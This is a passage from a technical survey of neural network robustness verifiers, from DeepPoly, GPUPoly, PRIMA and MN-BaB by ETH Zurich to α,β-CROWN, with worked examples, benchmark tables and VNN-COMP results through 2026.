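| MNIST | Fully connected, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
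| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly had a large advantage on the fully connected networks, where it was also up to seven times faster. One likely reason is that it treated fewer ReLUs as unstable. Singh and colleagues counted these ReLUs for each analysis on the two smallest MNIST networks, and DeepPoly had fewer at every ε.

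The gains were much smaller on the three large DiffAI-trained convolutional networks. DeepPoly was also slower than DeepZ on these networks, taking 400 seconds instead of 133 on ConvSuper and 331 seconds instead of 46 on the CIFAR-10 network. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer, and DeepZ made better use of this.

DeepPoly was not the most precise tool in every test, although the paper claims it was "always more precise" than the others. In the paper's own results, DeepZ proved slightly more on ConvBig at ε = 0.2 and on a small DiffAI-trained MNIST network for ε up to 0.1. At ε = 0.12 on the small network, DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%.

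Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotation with interpolation, where each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. They describe this as the first such proof. The proof covers one image of a handwritten 3 and the network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees.

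DeepPoly needs an interval for every pixel, and together these intervals form a box that contains all the rotated images but also many images that are not rotations of the 3. The proof failed with a single box for all the angles, even when the researchers computed it very precisely. They then divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree, split each range into 300 smaller steps to calculate its box, and ran DeepPoly on each box. All 220 proofs succeeded, taking about eight minutes in total. This result covers one image on a small network. The group later developed dedicated methods for geometric changes.

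### ERAN, the common toolbox

Users of the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* choose a network, a specification and an abstract domain. The main domain options are DeepZ, DeepPoly, GPUPoly (a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors), and two slower variants, RefineZono and RefinePoly, which tighten the bounds with optimization solvers. RefinePoly also adds PRIMA's joint constraints.

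ERAN handles fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. A residual network contains shortcuts that carry a layer's values past the layers that follow and add them back in later. The available specifications are

- ℓ∞ balls around an image,
- input regions in the form of a zonotope,
- the safety properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks,
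- geometric transformations such as rotation,
- deformations that move pixels instead of changing their intensity, with a limit on how far each pixel may move and, optionally, on how much neighbouring movements may differ.

For each image, ERAN reports whether it proved the property, found an adversarial example, or did neither. It searches for adversarial examples whenever a proof fails.

A complete mode passes the bounds from DeepZ or DeepPoly to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Each of these variables can represent whether an unstable ReLU is active. Tighter bounds leave fewer unstable ReLUs and so fewer of these variables. ETH Zurich lists average times between 1.1 and 15.5 seconds for the four ACAS Xu properties that apply to all 45 networks, and up to 111 seconds for the others. The solver's answers are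 not sound under floating-point arithmetic, so this mode lacks a guarantee that DeepZ and DeepPoly provide on their own.

### GPUPoly skips work that cannot help

DeepPoly took minutes per image on large convolutional networks. GPUPoly, which Müller and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2021, runs the same analysis on a graphics processor (GPU) and proves the same properties.

Back-substitution through an affine layer is a matrix multiplication, which GPUs are very good at. Suppose each row of a matrix M contains the coefficients of one neuron's current bound, and F contains the weights of the layer to substitute. The product M·F then gives the new coefficients for all the neurons at once.

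For convolutional layers, most of these coefficients are zero. A neuron that uses a 3 × 3 filter depends only on a 3 × 3 window of the previous layer. If that layer uses 2 × 2 filters, the window one layer further back is 4 × 4. In general, a window of width W grows to (W − 1)s + f, where the filter has width f and moves s positions at each step. GPUPoly calculates these windows in advance and stores only the coefficients inside them. Implementations that relied on standard GPU libraries ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

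GPUPoly also skips back-substitution where it can't improve the result. The ReLU rule is exact for stable ReLUs, so tighter input bounds would not make the analysis more precise. GPUPoly therefore starts with a fast box analysis of the whole network, then back-substitutes only for neurons whose intervals contain both negative and positive values. It rechecks the intervals during back-substitution and drops a neuron once it is found to be stable. After each ReLU layer, it uses the improved bounds to update the boxes of later layers.

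GPUPoly was much faster than the older version, which ran on a 14-core processor. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, the median time per image fell from 8.3 seconds to 9 milliseconds. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI, it fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000. GPUPoly achieved these times even though floating-point soundness doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

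Müller and colleagues then tested GPUPoly on residual networks for CIFAR-10, using the first 1,000 test images:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proven | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
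| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The last result is the best known, with a median proof time of 34.5 milliseconds for a network of almost a million neurons. A small number of images took far longer. An earlier abstract, in the conference record of *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), gives about 22 seconds for a network of the same size and depth.

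The short times depend heavily on training. DiffAI leaves few unstable ReLUs, so GPUPoly can usually skip most of the back-substitution. In their poster for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues name adversarially trained networks as an exception, where GPUPoly has the same running time as DeepPoly. An adversarially trained ResNet18 took more than 20,000 times as long as the DiffAI version, even though ε was much smaller. But the adversarially trained network classified 82% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with only 37% for the DiffAI version.

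## Why do neuron-by-neuron bounds stall, and what do joint constraints and case splits add?

DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN approximate each unstable ReLU separately, so their bounds allow combinations of ReLU outputs that no input produces. Joint constraints and case splits can exclude these combinations, but fitting each ReLU more closely does not.

### The triangle relaxation and its limit

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. It bounds an unstable ReLU with all three sides of a triangle, while DeepPoly drops one of the two lower sides. Applying the triangle relaxation to every unstable ReLU gives a linear program (LP), which a standard solver can optimize exactly.

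In the two-neuron example, a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, p = ReLU(a), q = ReLU(b) and y = p + q. The triangles still allow p = q = 1.5, so the LP gives a maximum of 3 for y, the same as DeepPoly's bound. The true maximum is 2.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on trained networks. They showed that a large class of verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, can't give tighter bounds than the triangle LP. Some verifiers work on the dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. The paper also proved that the best dual bound equals the LP's, so these verifiers have the same limit.

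They then computed the limit itself. For every hidden neuron they solved one LP for the lower bound and one for the upper bound, and for every wrong class they solved a final LP. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. For comparison, they ran a fast approximation of the LP, an exact solver with a time limit of one hour, and a multi-step attack. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as percentages of the test images:

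| Training | ε | Withstood the attack | Proven by exact solver | Proven by triangle LP | Proven by fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 90% | 87% | 74% | 65% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 80% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 94% | 89% | 77% | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 38% | 29% |
| With a relaxation | 0.1 | 87% | 86% | 83% | 82% |

On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, solving the LP to optimality raised certified accuracy from 29% to 38%, but the exact solver reached 66%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust, but the triangle LP could not prove it, even on a network with only 200 hidden neurons. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

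The barrier nearly disappeared on the network in the last row, which was trained to minimize a bound from the same kind of relaxation. On that network, the LP came within three percentage points of the exact solver. Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier need not prevent certified training from working.

They also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The true threshold lies between the two values, so a weak attack could also make these factors larger.

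### RefineZono uses exact solvers on selected neurons

A solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), like the one in ERAN's complete mode, can get past the barrier because it treats every ReLU exactly. In the two-neuron example, it would return the exact maximum, 2. Running such a solver on a whole network usually takes too long, so *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combines MILP solving with DeepZ in a verifier called RefineZono.

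RefineZono runs DeepZ layer by layer and recomputes some of the intervals before each ReLU. In the early layers it uses a MILP that describes the network exactly up to that point. In later layers, where this becomes too slow, it uses the triangle LP. DeepZ's ReLU rule then uses the tighter interval, which gives a smaller parallelogram, or no approximation if the neuron turns out to be stable.

RefineZono gives priority to neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights. On the fully connected MNIST networks, the solver had at most one second for each bound. When it runs out of time, it still returns a valid bound, though not the tightest.

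On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono proved 38% of the properties, compared with 30% for DeepPoly and 12% for DeepZ. It took 826 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took less than one. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, RefineZono proved 67% and DeepPoly proved 47%. RefineZono proved more properties than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same number on the other four. In convolutional networks, it refined only the fully connected layers because the convolutional layers had too many unstable neurons.

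Singh and colleagues also used DeepZ's bounds to speed up complete verification. On a small three-layer MNIST network, a MILP solver took 123 seconds per image when it started from box bounds and 28 seconds with DeepZ's.

### Constraining several ReLUs together

In the two-neuron example, |a| + |b| never exceeds 2. Since ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|),

2p + 2q = a + b + |a| + |b| ≤ a + b + 2.

This constraint involves both ReLUs, so a pair of single-neuron triangles can't express it. Because a + b = 2x₁, it gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property y ≤ 2.5.

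Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, built the verifier kPoly to find such constraints automatically. Their own worked example has the same hidden layer but the output p + 2q, for which the joint constraint lowers the upper bound from 5 to 4. kPoly proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the ReLUs of a layer into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
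2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound the sums of the ReLU inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. Two ReLUs give eight constraints, on a, −a, b, −b, a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b. In the example, these describe the diamond exactly.
3. It cuts the resulting shape into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within a piece, every ReLU is linear.
4. It computes the convex hull of the pieces, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The sides of the hull are the joint constraints.
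5. It passes the constraints from all groups to an LP solver.

The number of pieces doubles with every ReLU added to a group, and computing the hull takes exponential time in the worst case. kPoly therefore computes exact hulls only for two or three ReLUs. For groups of five, it combines the constraints of all the triples in the group.

On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, joint constraints on pairs of neurons made the output box's volume about nine million times smaller than triangles alone did. The box has ten dimensions, so each score's interval became about five times narrower on average. With triples, the intervals became about eight times narrower.

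To isolate the effect of joint constraints, Singh and colleagues ran kPoly on 100 images, first with triangles alone and then with joint constraints. The number of proofs rose from 20 to 35 on a small convolutional MNIST network.

### PRIMA handles more groups

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation needed for the hulls. A polyhedron can be described by its corners or by its inequalities. Convex hulls are easy to compute from corners and intersections from inequalities, but converting between the two descriptions is NP-hard in general. kPoly does this conversion exactly for each small group, whereas PRIMA approximates the hull in polynomial time. The approximation always contains the true hull, so the method remains sound.

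PRIMA can process up to a hundred times as many groups as kPoly. The groups usually contain three to five neurons and may overlap, so one neuron can appear in several constraints. PRIMA also handles sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. Müller and colleagues report that it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. They also verified a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

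The next table combines kPoly's published results with those the SRI Lab lists for PRIMA. Each row covers the first 1,000 test images, and the last column gives an upper bound on how many are robust.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 312 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 316 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
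| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 158 | 179 | 347 | 598 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 711 | 648 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network, certified training | 8/255 | 243 | 243 | 245 | 249 | 253 |

On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, kPoly took an average of 464 seconds per image and PRIMA took 395. PRIMA's gains on ConvSmall and ConvBig come from both joint constraints and an exact MILP encoding of some of the last layers. On the residual network, DeepPoly had already proven 243 of at most 253 robust images, so PRIMA could add at most 10. On the first two networks, which had ordinary training, about 300 images remained undecided even with PRIMA.

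Convex relaxations can also get past the barrier without constraining several ReLUs jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but relates its output to all the neurons that feed into it instead of only to their weighted sum. In the two-neuron example, p is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, q is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2. Neither approach is always tighter than the other, but Ferrari, Müller and colleagues note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) that joint constraints on groups of ReLUs have given better results in practice.

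### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases, bounds each one and splits those that remain undecided. In the two-neuron example, the bound without a split is 3, which does not prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on the sign of a gives two cases:

- If a ≤ 0, then p = 0 and y = q, which is at most 2. This case is proven.
- If a ≥ 0, then p = a, and the triangle for q gives y ≤ a + ½b + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This is at most 3, so the case is undecided and the verifier splits it on the sign of b:
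  - If b ≤ 0, then q = 0 and y = a, which is at most 2.
  - If b ≥ 0, then q = b and y = a + b = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

The three final cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2.

To verify robustness, the verifier applies the same procedure to the margin, the correct class's score minus another class's score. It computes a lower bound on the margin in each case. If the bound is positive, the case is proven and the verifier prunes it, meaning it does not split it further. If the verifier finds an actual input with a negative margin, it has an adversarial example and can stop. Otherwise it splits the case again.

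Case splitting on n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ final cases, so it is only practical if the verifier can prune most of them early. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search tree.

The choice of which ReLU to split also matters, because splitting a ReLU makes it linear in both cases and removes its approximation error but may barely change the final bound. Trying every split and comparing the resulting bounds takes too long on all but the smallest networks, so verifiers estimate the improvement with a formula that is faster to compute. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) still treats the choice of neuron as the factor that scalability depends on.

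A verifier can also split the input region. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. For one of its properties, RefineZono divided the region into 6,300 smaller ones. For images, splitting ReLUs is far more efficient.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that checking every case does not by itself make a verifier complete. Suppose the property were y ≥ −0.5. In the case a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, y equals a and no ReLU remains to be split. If the verifier bounds a over the original input region, it gets a lower bound of −2 and cannot prove the property. It must also use the case's condition a ≥ 0.

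### MN-BaB combines joint constraints with splitting

MN-BaB, the complete verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, uses PRIMA's joint constraints to bound each case. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases, but solving an LP for every case would be slow. MN-BaB therefore includes the constraints in DeepPoly's back-substitution, which runs efficiently on a GPU.

It does this with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on constraints. In the two-neuron example, the joint constraint states that a + b + 2 − 2p − 2q is never negative. Adding a non-negative multiple of this expression to y can only increase it, so for every γ ≥ 0,

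y ≤ p + q + γ(a + b + 2 − 2p − 2q).

With γ = 0, back-substitution gives the old bound of 3. With γ = ¼ it gives 2.5, and with γ = ½ the p and q terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 1, which is at most 2.

Split conditions get multipliers β in the same way. In the case above where y = a and a ≥ 0, subtracting β·a with β = 1 raises the lower bound on y from −2 to 0. MN-BaB also adjusts the slopes α of DeepPoly's lower lines. It improves all three sets of numbers by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every allowed value gives a sound bound.

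MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose the next split. A positive γ means that its constraint is limiting the bound, so MN-BaB scores each ReLU by how strongly such constraints depend on it. It then divides the score by the estimated amount of computation needed for the new bounds. This amount depends on which layer is split, because MN-BaB can reuse the bounds of earlier layers.

Ferrari and colleagues tested these components on two adversarially trained residual networks for CIFAR-10, which have the same architecture but different amounts of regularization. They used the first 100 test images and ε = 1/255:

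| Joint constraints | Splitting | ResNet6-A: proven | Average time | ResNet6-B: proven | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 30 | 0.4 s | 58 | 0.7 s |
| Yes | None | 39 | 13 s | 61 | 4 s |
| No | Earlier heuristic | 42 | 247 s | 61 | 78 s |
| Yes | Earlier heuristic | 47 | 213 s | 63 | 66 s |
| Yes | MN-BaB's heuristics | 55 | 171 s | 67 | 38 s |

At most 75 images were robust on ResNet6-A and at most 71 on ResNet6-B. Joint constraints and splitting each helped, and using both verified more images than using either alone. The gains were larger on ResNet6-A, which had weaker regularization and was harder to verify. Joint constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Average times improved much less, partly because the images that reached the time limit dominate the average.

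On some older benchmarks, MN-BaB did slightly worse than ERAN with PRIMA and a partial MILP. For the small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.12, ERAN verified 73.2% of the images, the upper bound, while MN-BaB verified at most 71.0%. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that such networks were no longer useful for comparing new verifiers.

The MN-BaB abstract reports gains of up to 28%, which matches the result on ResNet8-A, the hardest residual network tested. There, MN-BaB proved 23 of 100 images robust, and β-CROWN, a competing branch-and-bound verifier, proved 18. MN-BaB took an average of 371 seconds per image. Up to 70 of the images may have been robust, so MN-BaB left as many as 47 of them undecided within its time limit, although the method is complete in theory.

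## How did the ETH Zurich tools fare in VNN-COMP, and why did α,β-CROWN overtake them?

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers by developers of one of the tools, who chose the networks, time limits and rival verifiers and could put more effort into tuning their own method. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has tested verifiers on common problems every year since 2020. ERAN shared third place in 2021, and MN-BaB came second in 2022. α,β-CROWN, which extends the CROWN verifier, won in both years and was still first in 2026.

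### How the competition works

Each problem in VNN-COMP, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark. Since 2021, the networks have come in ONNX, a standard file format, and the specifications in VNN-LIB, a format for describing the conditions a counterexample must meet. A tool can report that no counterexample exists, which means the property holds, or return a counterexample.

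The organisers run every tool on Amazon's cloud, and each team picks a machine from a short list. The machines cost about the same, but some have more processor cores and others have a GPU. According to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, teams choose their tools' parameters before the final test sets become public.

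The current scoring rules appear in the 2026 report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

- A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points.
- A wrong answer costs 150 points, so it cancels 15 correct ones. In 2021 and 2022 the penalty was 100.
- An "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing.

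For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. On one benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN earned 380 points and scored 100, while a rival with 330 points scored 86.8. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080, and a tool that cannot handle a benchmark's networks loses up to 100 points. Brix, Müller and colleagues acknowledge in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) that this scoring favours tools that support every benchmark.

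Several organisers also enter tools. For example, Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zurich worked on ERAN and MN-BaB and was joint first author of the 2022 report. The SRI Lab paid for the participants' test runs that year.

### ERAN in 2021 and MN-BaB in 2022

VNN-COMP 2020 was a friendly trial without a winner, and ERAN was one of eight tools that took part. Each team used its own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so the results were not comparable.

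Twelve teams competed on eight scored benchmarks in 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) gives α,β-CROWN 779.7 of 800 possible points. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, scored 705.0, ERAN scored 643.4, and OVAL, from Oxford, scored 581.8.

ERAN's place depended on how the organisers accounted for start-up time. They subtracted each tool's start-up time from its running times, then gave two extra points to the fastest tool on each instance and one to the second fastest. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU and 3.7 without it. Its score was 643.4 when they subtracted the matching value from each run. When they used a single value for all runs, its score fell to 581.1, just behind OVAL's 582.0, so the organisers awarded third place to both.

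The scores in this table also reflect counterexamples and speed:

| Benchmark | Networks | Proven by ERAN | Proven by α,β-CROWN | ERAN's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 125 | 138 | 78.8 | 90.7 |
| cifar10_resnet | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 43 | 58 | 80.6 | 100 |
| eran | Fully connected, ReLU and sigmoid, MNIST | 46 | 60 | 70.1 | 100 |
| marabou-cifar10 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1 | 98.1 | 100 |
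| mnistfc | Fully connected, MNIST | 34 | 49 | 84.7 | 100 |
| nn4sys | Database indexing | 67 | 70 | 80.2 | 100 |
| oval21 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 12 | 52.4 | 89.0 |
| verivital | With pooling layers, MNIST | 51 | 53 | 98.4 | 100 |

ERAN was good at finding counterexamples. It and α,β-CROWN each found 177, including those from an unscored ninth benchmark, more than any other tool. This explains ERAN's high score on marabou-cifar10, where almost every solved instance had a counterexample. ERAN fell behind on proofs, with 479 to α,β-CROWN's 589.

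ERAN did worst on oval21. The Oxford team had chosen ε separately for each image so that neither a standard attack nor a single-neuron relaxation would show whether the network was robust. ERAN came third even on the 72-instance benchmark that its own team had proposed.

The ERAN team gave several reasons why its tool was slow or stopped early. ERAN was the only entrant with fully sound floating-point arithmetic, apart from its calls to the LP solver, but the rules gave no points for this. It used 64-bit numbers, which can be up to 16 times slower than 32-bit ones on some GPUs, and soundness quadrupled the number of operations.

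ERAN also needed a strong CPU for its solver and a strong GPU for GPUPoly. The competition's GPU machine had only eight virtual CPU cores, which the team reported as a bottleneck. The organisers added a machine with 32 cores and a GPU the following year. Finally, ERAN applied the same relaxations to every instance of a benchmark, so it could fail on an instance even when there was time left to try a more precise relaxation.

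In 2022, ETH Zurich instead entered MN-BaB, the verifier that combines joint constraints with branch and bound. It came second of 11, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of VeriNet. This appears to have been the lab's last entry. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists no ETH Zurich tool among the participants, and neither do Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

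### Inside α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN starts from almost the same bounds as ERAN, because CROWN and DeepPoly use the same relaxation. It then adjusts those bounds to the property and splits the problem into cases.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. α-CROWN improves these slopes by gradient ascent instead of choosing them by area. It calculates how the final bound changes with each slope and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound.

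In the two-neuron example, a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with both inputs between −1 and 1. If both lower lines have slope α, the lower bound on y is −2α. CROWN's rule starts with α = 1, which gives a bound of −2. Gradient ascent then lowers α to 0, which raises the bound to 0, the true minimum of y.

α-CROWN also optimises the slopes behind the bounds on hidden neurons, together with those for the output. Tighter intervals for hidden neurons shrink the relaxation of their ReLUs. The result can therefore be better than that of a triangle LP with fixed intervals, and the α,β-CROWN team did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds in 2021. This does not overcome the convex relaxation barrier, because the limit that Salman and colleagues computed already includes the best triangle bounds for every hidden neuron. Splitting can overcome it.

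The β stands for the Lagrange multipliers on split conditions. MN-BaB uses these multipliers too, and gradient ascent finds their values as it does for the slopes.

With these multipliers, the tool can bound a case using only CROWN's matrix multiplications, without calling an LP solver. These multiplications use the same network weights for every case, so a GPU can bound many cases in one batch. For smaller networks, the tool also uses a mixed-integer solver, starting from α-CROWN's bounds.

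Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that hold for every combination of neuron values the network can produce but rule out some points in the relaxation. The joint constraints of kPoly and PRIMA are examples. GCP-CROWN includes general cutting planes in bound propagation, and BICCOS infers them from the branch-and-bound search. Brix and colleagues credit ERAN with introducing constraints of this kind to the competition in 2021. By 2022 the top two tools both had them, with MN-BaB using multi-neuron constraints and α,β-CROWN using cutting planes generated by a solver.

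Clip-and-Verify, new in 2025, removes the parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample and uses the smaller region to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds. In the two-neuron example, DeepPoly's upper bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have x₁ > 0.5, and Clip-and-Verify can remove the rest of the region.

The verifier can therefore restrict x₁ to the range from 0.5 to 1. Both a and b then lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, and the upper lines of the ReLUs become 0.8a + 0.4 and 0.8b + 0.4. Their sum is 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the property is proved without splitting any ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping can cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

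### The competition in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds on the network with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a case failed so that the search can avoid similar ones. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses abstract interpretation with several kinds of zonotope, so it belongs to the same family as AI2 and DeepZ.

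Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants. The table shows the four leaders and SuperSimple, a baseline that came ninth. The last column covers the new benchmark challenging_certified_training_2026, which has 60 instances.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
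| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 33 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 20 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 11 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also earned all 600 possible points in the extended track, which contained the six less popular benchmarks. NeuralSAT solved almost as many instances as PyRAT but lost points through wrong answers.

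Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer solving and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new".

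Bak had years of experience in the field and is one of the organisers. His group's older verifier nnenum, which ran without a GPU and supported fewer benchmarks, scored 489.3 in the same competition.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple to show how far a non-expert can get with simple methods, and which benchmarks have become too easy. It searches for a counterexample with a multi-step attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, without ever splitting the problem into cases. If all three fail, it returns "unknown".

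On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Kaulen also proposed challenging_certified_training_2026. It covers six convolutional image classifiers that had undergone certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties (5%), and on 14% of those for one wide CIFAR-10 network.

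From each network he then drew two properties that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three that had timed out. The slow and timed-out properties show that even certified training does not always make complete verification fast. Including so many of them made the selection especially hard for α,β-CROWN, which still solved the most instances. It proved 27 properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple proved none but found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leaders.

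### What explains the lead?

GPUs may help explain why α,β-CROWN overtook the ETH tools. All the teams in 2020 used CPUs, while the top three in 2022 used GPU machines. But in 2021, ERAN and OVAL also ran on the GPU machine, and both finished behind VeriNet, which used only CPUs. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN both relied on branch and bound, as did the top three in 2022. Brix and colleagues conclude that successful tools use GPUs to handle tight encodings of the problem efficiently. Ladner and colleagues name GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound as the best approach in 2026.

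The 2021 residual networks show roughly how much precision this adds. Plain CROWN, and hence DeepPoly, can verify about half of the images that withstand an attack on the smaller network and a third of those on the larger one. That would be a little over 30 of the benchmark's 72 images. ERAN, with joint constraints and a partial mixed-integer encoding, verified 43, VeriNet 48 and α,β-CROWN 58. ERAN's slower arithmetic may explain part of its deficit, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the method.

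Ferrari and colleagues provide better evidence in their tests of MN-BaB, where joint constraints and splitting each raised the number of proofs. SuperSimple allows a rougher comparison for α,β-CROWN itself. Without case splits or a GPU, SuperSimple produced 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. This figure probably understates what α-CROWN can do in ordinary use, because some benchmark creators had removed images that CROWN could already verify.

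A verifier's score also depends on how many kinds of network it supports. OVAL used β-CROWN's bounds, branch and bound, and a GPU, yet it scored 198 points less than α,β-CROWN in 2021. About 163 of those points came from the residual benchmark, which OVAL did not enter, and the benchmark with sigmoid networks, which it did not support. OVAL won the oval21 benchmark and beat α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. ERAN entered every benchmark, so missing features do not explain why it trailed α,β-CROWN.

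The α,β-CROWN team has proposed many benchmarks, which could tilt the competition in its favour. In 2021 it proposed only cifar10_resnet and would have won without that benchmark. In 2026 it proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. On the other 17, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,700 points, Vibecheck about 1,633 and PyRAT 1,433.

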